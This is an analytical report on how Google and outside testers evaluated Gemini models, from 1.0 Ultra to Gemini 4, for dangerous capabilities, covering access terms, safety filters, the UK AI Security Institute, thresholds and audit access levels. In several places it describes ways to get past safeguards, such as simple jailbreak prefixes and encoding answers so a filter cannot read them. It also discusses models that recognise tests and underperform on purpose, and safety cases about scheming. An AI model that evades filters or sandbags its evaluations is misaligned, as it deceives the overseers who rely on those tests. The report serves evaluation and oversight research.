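Google's conclusion of "unlikely" therefore can't rest on the 50 answers alone. It also depends on a judgement about the effect an answer would have, given factors such as whether the information is already easy to find and whether a beginner could act on it. That judgement may well have been right, and experts in the field are the best people to make it, but the number of questions adds little to its reliability.

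### Were the models too weak for this to matter?

Google's best defence is that Gemini 1.0 was so far from being dangerous that imprecise tests were enough to show it. In May 2024, Google announced rules for future models that might reach dangerous levels of ability. In a statement quoted by Semafor, it called the risks "beyond the reach of present-day models".

Suppose that, on a made-up scale, a model becomes dangerous at 80 points, and that Ultra scored 20 on a test that could have understated its ability by as much as 15. Its true level would be at most 35, so Google could safely release it even though the test was crude. The argument requires only rough estimates of Ultra's ability and of the level at which a model becomes dangerous.

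This is convincing for hacking and self-proliferation. Ultra managed entry-level challenges but struggled with longer ones, and a better prompt seems unlikely to have made it a capable independent attacker. Pro's poor results on the Carnegie Mellon researchers' web tasks support this conclusion. Pro could probably have done better with more persistence, but hardly well enough to run a complicated attack.

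Ultra was also roughly as good as GPT-4, which people had been using for almost a year when Ultra came out. Anyone who wanted a model that capable for harmful purposes could already use GPT-4. So even if Google had underestimated Ultra, releasing it probably added little danger, unless Ultra was unusually good at something harmful or unusually easy to jailbreak.

The defence is weaker for persuasion, because the models did sometimes deceive people and Google doesn't say how far they were from a worrying level. It is also less certain for CBRN information. Ultra was strong on textbook knowledge, as its MMLU score showed, and weak on long tasks. That weakness protects the public if the danger is a model carrying out a plan by itself, but it doesn't help much if the danger is a model supplying one missing fact or correcting one mistake for a person who does the rest. The gap between textbook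 knowledge and the knowledge needed for a weapon is probably large, but readers have to rely on the experts for that, since Google's summary gives no scale for measuring it.

Google was probably right that Gemini 1.0 posed no catastrophic risk, and the models' weakness is better evidence for this than the CBRN tests are. But that evidence holds only while the models stay weak. If a later model scored 70 on the same made-up scale, the same 15-point error could put its true level at 85, above the danger line. Early-warning tests are supposed to show when models are getting close to that line, and a developer that keeps underestimating its models will get the warning late.

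## The outside testers who were given Gemini Ultra before release

Both Google's own staff and outside groups tested Ultra for dangerous capabilities. In 2023, Google began working with what it calls "a small set of independent external groups" and gave them a checkpoint of Ultra from December of that year. The public got access to Ultra on 8 February 2024, so the groups had this checkpoint for at most about ten weeks before then. Google didn't name the groups or say how many there were.

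### What the testers could do

Google chose the groups for their expertise in subjects that governments had singled out, for example in the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on AI risks that 28 countries signed in November 2023. According to *Gemini*, Google gave the groups guidance on the scope of their tests and made its own experts available to help. The groups designed their own tests and prompts and wrote their reports independently of Google.

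The outside testers had black-box access. Some used the API, which let them send questions in large batches, and others used a chat window. Google didn't give them the pre-trained model or the weights, and they couldn't search the training data. The version they tested had been through safety training and had safety filters on by default. Groups using the API could turn some of the filters down or off.

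The groups could also change some settings that control how the model picks each word. The best known is temperature. A model gives every possible next word a score z and picks each word with a probability proportional to e^(z/T), where T is the temperature. A higher temperature makes unlikely words more likely to be picked. Another setting, top-k, limits the choice to the k most likely words. Top-p limits it to the smallest group of words whose probabilities add up to at least p.

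These settings can determine whether a tester ever sees a harmful answer. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a model starts its reply to a dangerous request with a refusal 99% of the time and with "Sure" 1% of the time. At a temperature of 2, the odds of a refusal drop from 99:1 to √99:1, or about 10:1, so "Sure" comes up about 9% of the time. But at a temperature of 1 with top-p set to 0.95, the model can only choose the refusal, so "Sure" never comes up. Control over these settings therefore gives testers an advantage over ordinary chat users, though Google doesn't say how far the groups could change them.

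Google lists the subjects the groups covered but doesn't describe their tests. The table shows what a competent tester could and couldn't have found out under these terms.

| Subject | What a tester could find out | What the terms ruled out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Autonomous replication | Whether Ultra, connected to the tester's own tools, could do steps such as renting a server or installing software | A trial in which Ultra copies and runs its own weights; whether further training would supply the missing skills |
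| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | Whether Ultra refused hostile requests; how accurate its answers were when it didn't | What Ultra would say without safety training; what a thief could get from the weights |
| Cyber capabilities and security | Which hacking challenges Ultra could solve; whether known jailbreaks worked | How well Ultra could hack after training on hacking; attacks that someone computes from the weights |
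| Bias and unequal treatment | Whether answers changed when only the group mentioned in the prompt changed | Whether a bias came from the training data or from later tuning |
| Neutrality and factual accuracy | How often Ultra took sides or stated something false | Whether Ultra had memorised a correct answer from its training data |
| Robustness and information hazards (true information that does harm if it spreads) | Whether rewording a question changed the answer; whether Ultra revealed what looked like private details | Whether those details were really in the training data |

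The terms did little to hinder testing for societal risks, because bias and false statements show up in the outputs. They hindered testing for weapons and hacking risks much more, because the tester needs to know the most a determined person could get out of the model.

How much the groups learned also depends on how they worked. Stein-Perlman (2024), in *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, distinguishes red-teaming from model evaluation. In red-teaming, a few subject experts each spend perhaps ten hours trying to draw out dangerous behaviour. In model evaluation, specialists run a largely automated set of tests that they may have spent 10,000 hours developing, about three months' work for 20 people. A group that already had such a set could easily have run it on Ultra within a few weeks, but nobody could have built one in that time. Google reports that the groups did both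 structured evaluations and red-teaming, but not which method they used for each subject.

### Why Google wanted the filters on

Google let the groups using the API turn some filters off, but it wanted most of the testing done with filters on. Google says it wanted the test to be "reflective of an end-user's interaction" and to cover more than the safety of the model alone.

This is a sensible aim because people use the whole system, and a gap in a filter can hurt them even if the model is well trained. A test with the filters off can't find that gap or show whether the filters block harmless questions, as they did when the Carnegie Mellon researchers tested Pro.

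Testing with filters on measures how often harmful answers get through, which can be very different from how often the model writes them. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to 20% of hostile questions and a filter catches 95% of those answers. With the filter on, a tester sees harmful answers to only 1% of the questions, and has about a 60% chance of seeing none in 50 questions. With the filter off, the same tester would see about ten. The 1% rate applies to users who can't get past the filter, but the rate is 20% for someone who has found a way past it, perhaps by asking for the answer in a code the filter can't read.

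Google ran its own content-safety tests on the API models without filters, "to understand the safety profile of the model itself". The outside groups would have needed the same conditions to check Google's conclusions about the model. Those using the API could turn off some of the filters, but Google doesn't say how much of their testing they did that way.

It's also unclear which end user Google had in mind. The groups tested an API version of Ultra, while nearly everyone who used Ultra after its release used Gemini Advanced, which ran a separately tuned version with its own filters. The few customers Google approved for the API had access more like the groups'. But developers using Pro could turn down some of the filters, and if that was also true of Ultra, a test with every filter on did not represent what those customers could do.

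Stein-Perlman argues that evaluators should get somewhat deeper access than users will. If they fail to find a dangerous ability with the filters and refusals removed, that is stronger evidence that users, who have to get past both, won't find it either. He suggests that the company should either switch off each protection for the test or argue openly that users can't get around it. Otherwise, a biologist hired to test the model may be stopped by a filter that wouldn't stop a skilled attacker.

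The rule seems right to me as a matter of logic, and the costs look modest.

A company that can offer an API with filters can presumably offer one without them. He lists the risk of leaks and the staff time needed as objections, and Anthropic did report that working with the evaluator METR took significant engineering support. A commenter on the article recalls someone at one of the AI companies making a sharper objection, that outside evaluators are slow and the companies are far better at bringing out what their models can do. That is hearsay, but if it's true, outsiders who also have less access are even more likely to miss something.

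### What Google published of the findings

Google published the terms of the testing but none of the external groups' findings. It says external groups periodically report their results to its internal team and governance groups. It doesn't say whether any external group found a dangerous ability or disagreed with Google's own testers, or whether Google changed Ultra as a result.

The groups' independence therefore did little for the public. Readers can't tell how thorough the tests were or whether they found problems. Google may well have benefited, since a group free to choose its own tests can catch mistakes that the company's staff overlook.

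Google also had outsiders test Gemini Advanced. It collected feedback from 120 "power users, key influencers, and thought-leaders", and 50 more power users tested the product through a vendor. A third group, with backgrounds in security, tried jailbreaks and prompt injection (hiding instructions in material that the model reads). Only this last group's work is very relevant to deliberate misuse, and Google gives neither the group's size nor its results.

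### The UK AI Safety Institute

The UK government's AI Safety Institute, renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, is the only outside tester of Ultra whose identity is known. Its role became public in pieces, mostly through the press.

The arrangement began in May 2023, when Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, got the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to agree to give his government early access to their models. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports that the government then asked for the models' weights and the companies refused. They feared that other governments would ask for the same, and they had spent millions protecting the weights from theft. Officials dropped the request after realising that they could run their planned tests through a chat interface.

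The government also worried that the companies would watch the tests. A company that knew the questions could adjust its model to pass them while the dangerous behaviour remained. The companies agreed not to log the institute's tests or make individual testers identify themselves. In return, the testers would not type classified information into the models. The institute had to trust the companies to honour the agreement. Google DeepMind (2026) has since described an alternative in which cryptographic checks keep the evaluator's questions hidden from Google and the weights hidden from the evaluator.

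When Google announced Gemini, it had not yet settled the terms for testing Ultra. Milmo's Guardian article, *Google releases new AI model with claim it can outperform ChatGPT* (2023), reported that Google was discussing Ultra tests with the institute. Hassabis said they were still working out how to do it. The plan covered only the most advanced models, so it left out Pro.

Two months later, on 5 February 2024, the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, announced in *Third progress report* (Hogarth, 2024) that it had begun testing advanced models before their release. He didn't name any. That week, the Financial Times reported that Google and other companies were pressing the institute to say how long its tests would take and what would happen if it found a risk. *AI developers want the UK to move faster in testing AI models*, a summary of that report, says the institute had access to unreleased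 models such as Gemini Ultra. Digital Watch's *Major tech companies urging UK to expedite AI safety tests* goes further and lists Ultra among the models being tested. Google released Ultra on 8 February.

The institute had no power to delay that release. Gale (2024), in *AI firms 'want clarity from UK over tests'*, quotes a government spokesperson who said of the companies that, if the institute found risks, "we would expect them to take any relevant action ahead of launching". They weren't legally bound to do so. Hogarth said the companies had agreed at the Bletchley summit that governments should test models before release, but Stein-Perlman suspects that reports of such a commitment were mistaken, because the summit's published account of the testing session contains no specific commitments.

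In May 2024, the AI Security Institute confirmed in *Our fourth progress report* that it had tested one frontier model before release, but again did not name it. The model was very probably Ultra. TIME names three models that the institute tested before release, and the other two, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, came out later that year. Stein-Perlman, also writing in May 2024, knew of only one recent case of a company giving an evaluator early access, and that company was Google.

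In January 2025, three people with knowledge of the matter told TIME that the institute had tested Ultra before release, and two of them said it had found no significant previously unknown risks. This is mildly reassuring, since the institute had less reason than Google to want a clean result. But it is a second-hand summary from anonymous sources, and it covers only previously unknown risks. If the institute had found that simple jailbreaks worked on Ultra, for example, the statement would still be true, because people already knew that such jailbreaks worked on other models.

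It is also unclear whether the institute was one of Google's unnamed groups. If so, the terms above applied to it. Otherwise, nobody has published its exact terms, including whether it could turn off any filters.

### Asking about a harmless virus

The institute used tests on Ultra that check for dangerous knowledge without asking dangerous questions. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, told TIME that testers can ask about a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one. He argued that if the model can plan advanced experiments on the harmless virus, it can do the same for the dangerous one.

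The method was a response to the ban on classified information, but it also avoids many of the problems with filters and refusals, because a question about a harmless virus is less likely to trigger either. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, which argues that companies should report test results both with and without their safeguards, uses a similar method on Gemini 1.5 Pro and three other models. The researchers, who had no access to versions without safeguards, tested the models' chemistry knowledge with questions mild enough to get past the filters. They measured compliance with harmful requests separately.

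Stand-in questions can make a model look more or less dangerous than it is. Google removed some high-risk material from Ultra's training data, so Ultra may have been worse at answering questions about a dangerous virus than about its harmless relative. But a model that is mediocre at general laboratory planning might still supply the one fact about a dangerous virus that an attacker is missing. The method works best for general skills, such as finding out why an experiment failed, but Google's published tests seemed to cover those skills least.

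Irving said that the science of evaluation was not yet strong enough to rule out all risks with confidence. He also said that some necessary experiments could only be done inside the companies, at least with the access the institute had.

### The results on five unnamed models

The AI Security Institute published detailed results in May 2024, but not for its early test of Ultra. Its *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* covers five models that were already public, under the code names Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* reports that the institute declined to say which companies' models it had tested. One of the five may have been a Gemini model, but the results don't show whether one was.

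They are still useful as a picture of what leading models could do a few months after Ultra's release:

| Area | Test | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chemistry and biology | More than 600 unpublished questions, written by experts | Most models did about as well as human experts |
| Hacking | 83 challenges for school students and 12 for university students, with three attempts at each | The best models solved over half of the school challenges but made little progress on the university ones |
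| Independent work | Software tasks that take an expert less than an hour, or more than four hours | Two models completed 20 to 40% of the short tasks and none of the long ones |
| Jailbreaks | Harmful questions combined with simple attacks, with five attempts at each | All four models tested complied at least once on almost every question |

The hacking results fit what Google reported for Ultra. The chemistry and biology results fit less easily with Google's conclusion about CBRN information. The human experts had PhDs or relevant work experience, could search the web and took up to an hour per question, and many of the questions required knowledge from particular papers or from laboratory work. Ultra was roughly as capable as the other leading models of the time, so it would probably have done well on these questions too. This doesn't contradict Google's conclusion, but the conclusion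 can't be based on the models lacking biological knowledge.

The jailbreak results weaken the case for testing with safeguards on. The institute used only ordinary API requests, such as an instruction to begin the answer with words of agreement. To check whether the attacks made the answers worse, it tried them on harmless questions about related subjects and found no substantial drop in accuracy. So both testers and attackers with black-box access can sometimes get past the refusals and see much of what a model knows.

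The institute wrote that its work gives no assurance that a model is "safe" or "unsafe". It shared the detailed findings on each model with the company that made that model.

### What changed with Gemini 1.5 Pro

Google gave outside groups access to a February 2024 checkpoint of its next model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. As before, they had access for a number of weeks through a chat window and an API. Google reported that they could turn the safety filters down or off, but this time it did not say that it wanted most testing done with the filters on. It paid the groups for their time. Some worked on the tests full-time and others for one to three days a week, and they checked in regularly with Google's teams. Google also published some high-level results.

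The groups that tested Ultra through the API could already turn some filters off, so Stein-Perlman slightly overstates the change by describing it as a move from sharing a model with filters to sharing one without them. But the change did make it easier for a tester who got no answer about a toxin to switch off the filter and ask again, to find out whether the model itself would refuse.

The groups testing Gemini 1.5 Pro still got a model that had been trained to refuse unsafe requests, and they couldn't train it further to undo this. The EU's later code of practice for AI companies calls for giving independent evaluators more access. As the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the code, this access can include the versions of a model with the fewest safety measures. Google gave the outside groups no such version of either Ultra or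 Gemini 1.5 Pro.

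## Outside testing of later Gemini models, from 2.5 Pro to Gemini 4

When Google tested Gemini 1.0 for dangerous capabilities, it didn't say what level of capability would be too dangerous. It first addressed this in May 2024, three months after Ultra's release, in its Frontier Safety Framework, a set of rules for detecting and responding to severe risks from its models. Google DeepMind has revised the framework three times since, most recently in April 2026.

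### Critical capability levels

The framework defines critical capability levels for several kinds of risk. A model that reaches one could pose a significant risk of severe harm unless Google adds protections. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) includes the first level for CBRN risks. A model reaches it if it can "significantly assist a low-resourced actor with dual-use scientific protocols", meaning procedures with both peaceful and harmful uses. The help must also make that person substantially more able to cause mass casualties than without generative AI.

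This standard is clearer than Google's earlier conclusion that Gemini 1.0 was "unlikely" to give information leading to catastrophic harm, because it specifies who gets the help and what to compare it with. Experts still have to judge what "significantly" means.

Google sets an internal alert threshold well below each critical level and tests its models at regular intervals. If a model stays under the threshold, Google assumes that no model it develops before the next round of tests will reach the critical level.

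Take the made-up scale from earlier, on which a model becomes dangerous at 80 points, and put the alert threshold at 60. If models never gain more than 20 points between rounds, a model below 60 can't have a successor above 80 before Google tests again. But suppose a model scores 58 because the testers missed 15 points of its ability. Its true level is 73. A successor that is 10 points better is at 83, past the danger line, and no test has raised an alert. The buffer has to cover testing error as well as progress:

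critical level − alert threshold ≥ progress between tests + testing error

Google used this reasoning for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its tests of the previous generation, Gemini 2.0, had made it confident that 2.5 was unlikely to reach any critical level.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro came out before its safety report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report, saying the model beat rivals "by meaningful margins". Two weeks later, Nolan and Kahn (2025) drew attention to the missing report in the Fortune article *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*. A Google DeepMind spokesperson told them that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming", but didn't answer when asked whether the British or American government institutes had tested it.

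The details came out over five months, according to TIME, Fortune and a timeline in *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, by the campaign group PauseAI.

| Date in 2025 | What Google disclosed |
| --- | --- |
| 25 March | The model, with nothing on safety tests |
| 16 April | A short model card with a brief section on safety tests and no mention of outside testers |
| 28 April | A 17-page update with results for dangerous capabilities and a mention of unnamed "third-party external testers" |
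| Late June | A longer technical report, which still didn't name the testers |
| 29 August | The names of three outside testers, and confirmation that the UK AI Security Institute had received the model |

The results of the dangerous-capability tests therefore came 34 days after the release. Google had reported faster for Ultra, publishing the results on the day subscribers got the model.

Google said it had not yet published a model card for 2.5 Pro because the release was "experimental". Tulsee Doshi, its head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch on 3 April that Google wanted to collect feedback before the production launch, when it would publish the card. That would be a fair reason for a small trial, but TIME reports that days earlier Google had given the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users, saying it wanted to get it "into more people's hands asap".

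### Did Google break the Seoul commitments?

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and other AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The commitments are voluntary, and no country enforces them. Under commitment I, a company assesses the risks of a model before deploying it and considers results from external evaluations "as appropriate". Under commitment VIII, it explains "how, if at all," outsiders such as governments take part in the assessment.

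On 29 August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust" in an open letter, PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), which now lists 63 signatories. They asked the company to:

- count a model as deployed once the public can use it
- publish a timetable for the safety reports on all future models
- name the government agencies and other outsiders that test each model, with the dates of their tests

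Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) quotes a Google spokesperson as saying that the UK institute and other outsiders are among those who carry out "rigorous safety checks" on its models, including Gemini 2.5. The statement leaves out when these checks took place, and Google told TIME that it had shared 2.5 Pro with the institute only after releasing it.

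PauseAI argues that Google violated the spirit of commitment I and explicitly violated commitment VIII. The first charge is weaker, because Google says it ran its own tests before the release, and the phrase "as appropriate" lets the company decide whether it also needs outside tests.

The charge about commitment VIII is stronger, because Google wouldn't say whether governments had tested the model when reporters asked. The wording that PauseAI quotes sets no deadline, so Google could argue that it complied in August. But by that reasoning, a company could comply years after everyone had stopped using the model, which would make the pledge nearly worthless. The commitments allow companies to withhold information that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets, but it's hard to see how the name of a government institute would do either.

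Google had also made an earlier promise to the White House. It didn't cover Gemini 1.0 Pro, which was too weak, but Nolan and Kahn think 2.5 Pro was almost certainly strong enough to be covered.

Other companies were also late. OpenAI took 22 days to publish a safety report on its Deep Research tool, exactly as long as Google took to publish its first model card for 2.5 Pro. Joseph Miller, who runs PauseAI UK, told TIME that the group had focused on Google because DeepMind's headquarters are in London.

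The late access for the institute seems to me a more serious problem than the late paperwork.

The institute had tested Ultra before its release, when the findings could in principle have changed Google's plans. The institute couldn't have influenced the March release of 2.5 Pro, though its findings could have helped with later versions. Google also named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as testers. TIME doesn't give dates for their access, so it is unclear whether any outsider tested the model before its public release.

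### What the tests of 2.5 Pro found

Google found that 2.5 Pro had not reached any critical level but had reached an alert threshold in cybersecurity. The threshold belongs to the first level for "uplift", the help a model gives to a human attacker. Google responded by planning more frequent tests and speeding up its work on protections.

Unlike the summary for Gemini 1.0, the model card contains scores. On a set of tests in which the model attacks systems by itself, the March version solved 75 of 76 easy challenges, 10 of 13 medium ones and 1 of 13 hard ones. It solved a smaller share of a broader set of cybersecurity tests, with 6 of 8 easy challenges, 11 of 28 medium ones and 4 of 12 hard ones. Shevlane and colleagues had recommended this range of difficulty for early warnings. The easy attack challenges can no longer measure much improvement, but the hard ones still can.

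The CBRN results are harder to assess because they depend on experts' judgement. Google's experts assessed the model's answers to open-ended questions about successive steps toward causing harm. They found detailed and accurate technical knowledge that could lower barriers at several stages, but the model didn't "consistently or completely" get a user through the key bottlenecks. Google's conclusion therefore depended on the remaining gaps between steps, which a person with some training might be able to fill. Google no longer argued that its model lacked dangerous knowledge.

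Google also notes that users could already get much of this material from Gemini 2.0, sometimes by asking follow-up questions. That suggests the step from 2.0 to 2.5 was small, and that a tester who asked no follow-up questions would have underestimated 2.0.

Two weaknesses from the tests of Gemini 1.0 remained. For chemical risks, Google again had no open-ended questions of its own. It wrote that its outside testers covered chemistry, but it reported "solely on internal evaluations" for CBRN, so readers could see neither side's results. Google also again applied results from one version to another. When it updated the model in May, it repeated only some of the cybersecurity tests. The new version solved 22 of the 48 challenges in the broader set, compared with 21 before. For the other risks, Google relied on its tests of the March version, which is reasonable if the update changed little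 in the areas nobody retested.

Even so, the card was informative by industry standards. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares how three developers documented their chemical and biological tests that spring, and lists Gemini 2.5 Pro's report among those with the most detailed documentation. There is more reason to criticize Google for publishing its results late than for publishing few of them, except when it comes to outside testers.

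The list of risks had also changed. Google had tested Gemini 1.0 for persuasion, but the framework it applied to 2.5 Pro covered four other areas. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) covers persuasion again, as "harmful manipulation".

### Gemini 4 went to cyber defenders first

Google announced its next flagship model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September 2026. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that the company was withholding it from the public for now. The first users were cybersecurity specialists whom Google had vetted through its Fairwind Program. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that they got the model without its usual guardrails.

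The idea is to give people who repair software a head start over people who attack it. Google said that Argon had already found a critical flaw in software that hospitals use worldwide. Google opened the model to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on 13 October, 13 days after the defenders got access (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). That is enough time to find many flaws, but probably not enough for every hospital to install the repairs.

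Google did much the same with a stronger model two weeks later. *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026), dated 28 October, describes the model as the company's strongest, with state-of-the-art abilities in cybersecurity and long tasks. Only trusted defenders could use it at first, according to The Culled Criterion's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Carbon for Cyber Defense* (2026). The article also reports that Google turned the guardrails off when measuring Carbon's published cybersecurity scores, including 88.2% on the SEC-bench Pro benchmark. The site describes its writers as "AI-assisted", so the article is weaker evidence than Google's own pages.

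Measuring with the guardrails off is the right way to find out what a model can do. Google wanted the opposite from the groups that tested Ultra. But the defenders' job is to find flaws in other people's software, not to test the model's safety. They have no particular reason to work out how much the model would help a criminal, let alone to publish the answer.

Mills (2026) reports in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* that Google also took part in the US government's voluntary process for checking models before release. Mills adds that Bloomberg had reported that some Google employees were disappointed with Argon's performance, and that Google called the report inaccurate. As with Ultra on launch day, the public could not check who was right until it got the model.

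### The safety report on Argon

Google published a post on the model's safety, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), on the day of general release. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), dated the same month, is more than 90 pages long. The equivalent results for Gemini 1.0 fitted in a five-row table.

Google assesses Argon against critical capability levels for CBRN, cybersecurity, harmful manipulation and loss of control (models acting against their developer's wishes). It also reports "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research from its models, although they were automating some parts of the work.

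Elicitation and independent external testing, which hardly featured in the table for Gemini 1.0, now have their own sections. Google covers elicitation once for all the tests and again for cybersecurity and manipulation. External testing has a general section and further sections for CBRN, cybersecurity and manipulation.

The section on outside tests is still short, at roughly one page of a CBRN chapter of about 12. That is enough to name a tester, describe their access and summarise the findings, but an outside expert would need much more to judge whether the tests were any good.

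In the CBRN chapter, Google also covers "evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance" in less than a page. A model with evaluation awareness recognises that it is being tested, and could hide what it can do by giving poor answers on purpose.

This would undermine the calculations behind the earlier tests. The limit of about 6% after 50 harmless answers holds only if the model behaves the same way in tests as with users. If it recognises the test and behaves differently, 5,000 harmless answers would be no better evidence than 50. Deliberate underperformance also makes the buffer between the alert threshold and the critical level unreliable. Google can allow for testers who underestimate a model's score by 10 or 15 points, but a model that fails on purpose could score almost anywhere below its best.

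The results for 2.5 Pro were fairly reassuring on this point. It solved 2 of 11 challenges on situational awareness and 2 of 5 on acting unnoticed. A model that bad at understanding its situation probably couldn't have deceived its testers systematically. This argument gets weaker as models improve, because a model that can recognise tests might recognise a test of situational awareness and fail it on purpose.

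### What changed between Ultra and Argon

The table compares the three releases.

| | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 4 Argon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public release | 8 February 2024 | 25 March 2025 | 13 October 2026 |
| Results of dangerous-capability tests | Day of release | 34 days after release | Report dated October 2026 |
| Outside testers | Google named none; the press identified the UK institute | Google named the institute and three others, five months after release | Outside tests on CBRN, cybersecurity and manipulation; US government's voluntary process |
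| Access | Black-box, before release, with filters on by default | For the UK institute, only after release | For vetted defenders, 13 days early and without guardrails |
| Outsiders' findings | Google published none | Google left them out of its CBRN results | Sections in three chapters of Google's report |
| Danger thresholds | None stated | Critical levels, with lower alert thresholds | Critical levels |

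The clearest improvement is that by 2025 Google had written down a threshold for each risk. Readers of the Ultra results couldn't tell what result would have worried Google. The cybersecurity alert for 2.5 Pro shows that a test result could trigger a response.

Outside testing has changed less steadily. Google gave the UK institute earlier access to Ultra than to 2.5 Pro, a much more capable model. Google still decides how far outsiders are involved. The April 2026 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* provides for involving external parties "where required or appropriate", which is close to the wording of the Seoul commitments and leaves Google about as much discretion. The public still learns about outside tests mainly through Google, which keeps the weights and writes the report.

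### When a company can't rule out danger

Google concluded that Gemini 1.0 couldn't do much harm. As models improve, companies will more often have to conclude that they can't rule out a dangerous ability, and that conclusion needs quite different evidence.

As with an early warning, a few strong results are enough to reach it, and if the testers are wrong, the result is some unnecessary delay and protection. But the company then can't use the model's weakness as a reason to release it, and has to show that its safeguards work.

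Suppose people make N hostile requests, the model without safeguards would give a harmful answer to a share h of them, and the safeguards stop a share s of those answers. The expected number of harmful answers that get through is

N × h × (1 − s)

Google's case for Gemini 1.0 relied mainly on h being low. A company that can't rule out danger should assume that h is high, perhaps close to 1, in which case the risk depends mostly on s. If safeguards stop 99.9% of harmful answers, about 10 out of 10,000 hostile requests still succeed. To show at 95% confidence that no more than 0.1% get through, testers would need to try about 3,000 attacks and have none succeed.

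Even that would cover only the kinds of attack they tried. If 100 of the 10,000 people used a new jailbreak that worked half the time, they would get 50 harmful answers, about five times as many as everyone else combined. So the company also needs to know how bad the worst jailbreak is, and how quickly it can notice one and block the accounts using it. Google covers this for Argon in sections on jailbreak severity, monitoring after launch and action against accounts. None of this would help if someone stole the weights and ran the model elsewhere, so the company would also need evidence about its own security.

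Google's rules reflect this difference. When Google DeepMind (2025) updated its framework, it explained that once a model reaches a relevant critical level, the company must review a safety case before launch, with a detailed analysis of how it has reduced the risks "to manageable levels". It was also extending these reviews to large-scale use inside Google of models with advanced AI research abilities, since those could be dangerous even without a public release.

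A safety case is an argument, supported by evidence, that the risk is within an acceptable limit. Outsiders can check the argument as well as the model. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes such a review. The argument under review was that a model is unable to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. A reviewer can find a missing step in that argument without querying the model. But the case still relies on inability, as Google's conclusion about Gemini 1.0 did, so Google will need a different safety case once its models are able to scheme.

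## How the level of access changes what a safety test can show

In nearly every test of Gemini, the result depended on what the testers could do as well as on the model. Ultra gained six points on MMLU when Google combined 32 reasoned answers with a fallback. Gemini Pro scored zero in Tamil because Google's service blocked most of the translations. Pro also gave up on most web tasks, partly because of one sentence in the prompt. Both of Pro's low scores looked like a lack of ability, and testers could check for another explanation only by changing the test conditions.

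Access matters most when a model fails at a dangerous task, because a tester with more access can rule out more explanations other than a lack of ability. A claim that a model isn't dangerous rests on such failures, so it depends on access much more than a claim that the model is dangerous does.

### The argument for going beyond queries

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) makes the general case for deeper access. Its central point is that a model accepts too many possible inputs for anyone to try them all, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. They can find failures with a finite number of queries, but they can't rule out every failure without further assumptions about the model.

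An auditor who can only send queries can't examine a safety filter separately from the model behind it. A company that knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't help much, because the explanation often doesn't match how the model reached its answer.

Access to a model's internals gives auditors other kinds of evidence. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model flatters users by adapting its answers to their politics. With black-box access, the auditor can compare its answers to many conservative and liberal users, but might miss cases where it flatters them. With white-box access, the auditor can also check whether the model's internal activity differs between the two groups. If it doesn't, the model probably isn't adapting its answers to their politics. Casper and colleagues admit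 that methods for reading a model's internals are still imperfect.

Auditors with white-box access can also train the model further, which can bring out abilities that safety training has hidden but not removed. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access to documents, training data and the results of the company's own tests. Auditors who know what the company has already tried can spend their time on other tests.

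Google took the opposite view in 2021 while lobbying on a draft of the EU's AI Act. It wrote that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than access to source code, such as checking its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. But Google was arguing about source code, which reveals little about what a trained model has learned. Even if Google was right, its argument doesn't settle whether auditors need the weights or the ability to train the model.

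### Access levels AL1 to AL3

"Access" covers several things that a company can grant separately. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates model access, information about the model, and time. It combines the three into access levels, each of which includes everything in the level below it.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
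| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model access | Black-box, including versions without refusal training and with filters off | Grey-box: further training on the tester's own data, control over how the model picks words, and the probabilities of those words | White-box: a full view of the internals and the ability to change them |
| Information | Topics included in and excluded from the training data, the instructions the company gives the model, statements about the company's own tests, and how well the safeguards work | Detailed methods of the company's tests, and the settings used when the model runs | A breakdown of the training data, and full reports and transcripts of the company's tests |
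| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| When it might suit | Minor updates and low-risk models | Models with much greater abilities than earlier ones | Cases where the decision to release depends on the tests |

Under this scheme, a tester who gets a model without refusals or filters still has only black-box access if they can't see or change the model's internals. The guardrail-free access that cyber defenders got to Gemini 4 Argon would therefore also count as black-box.

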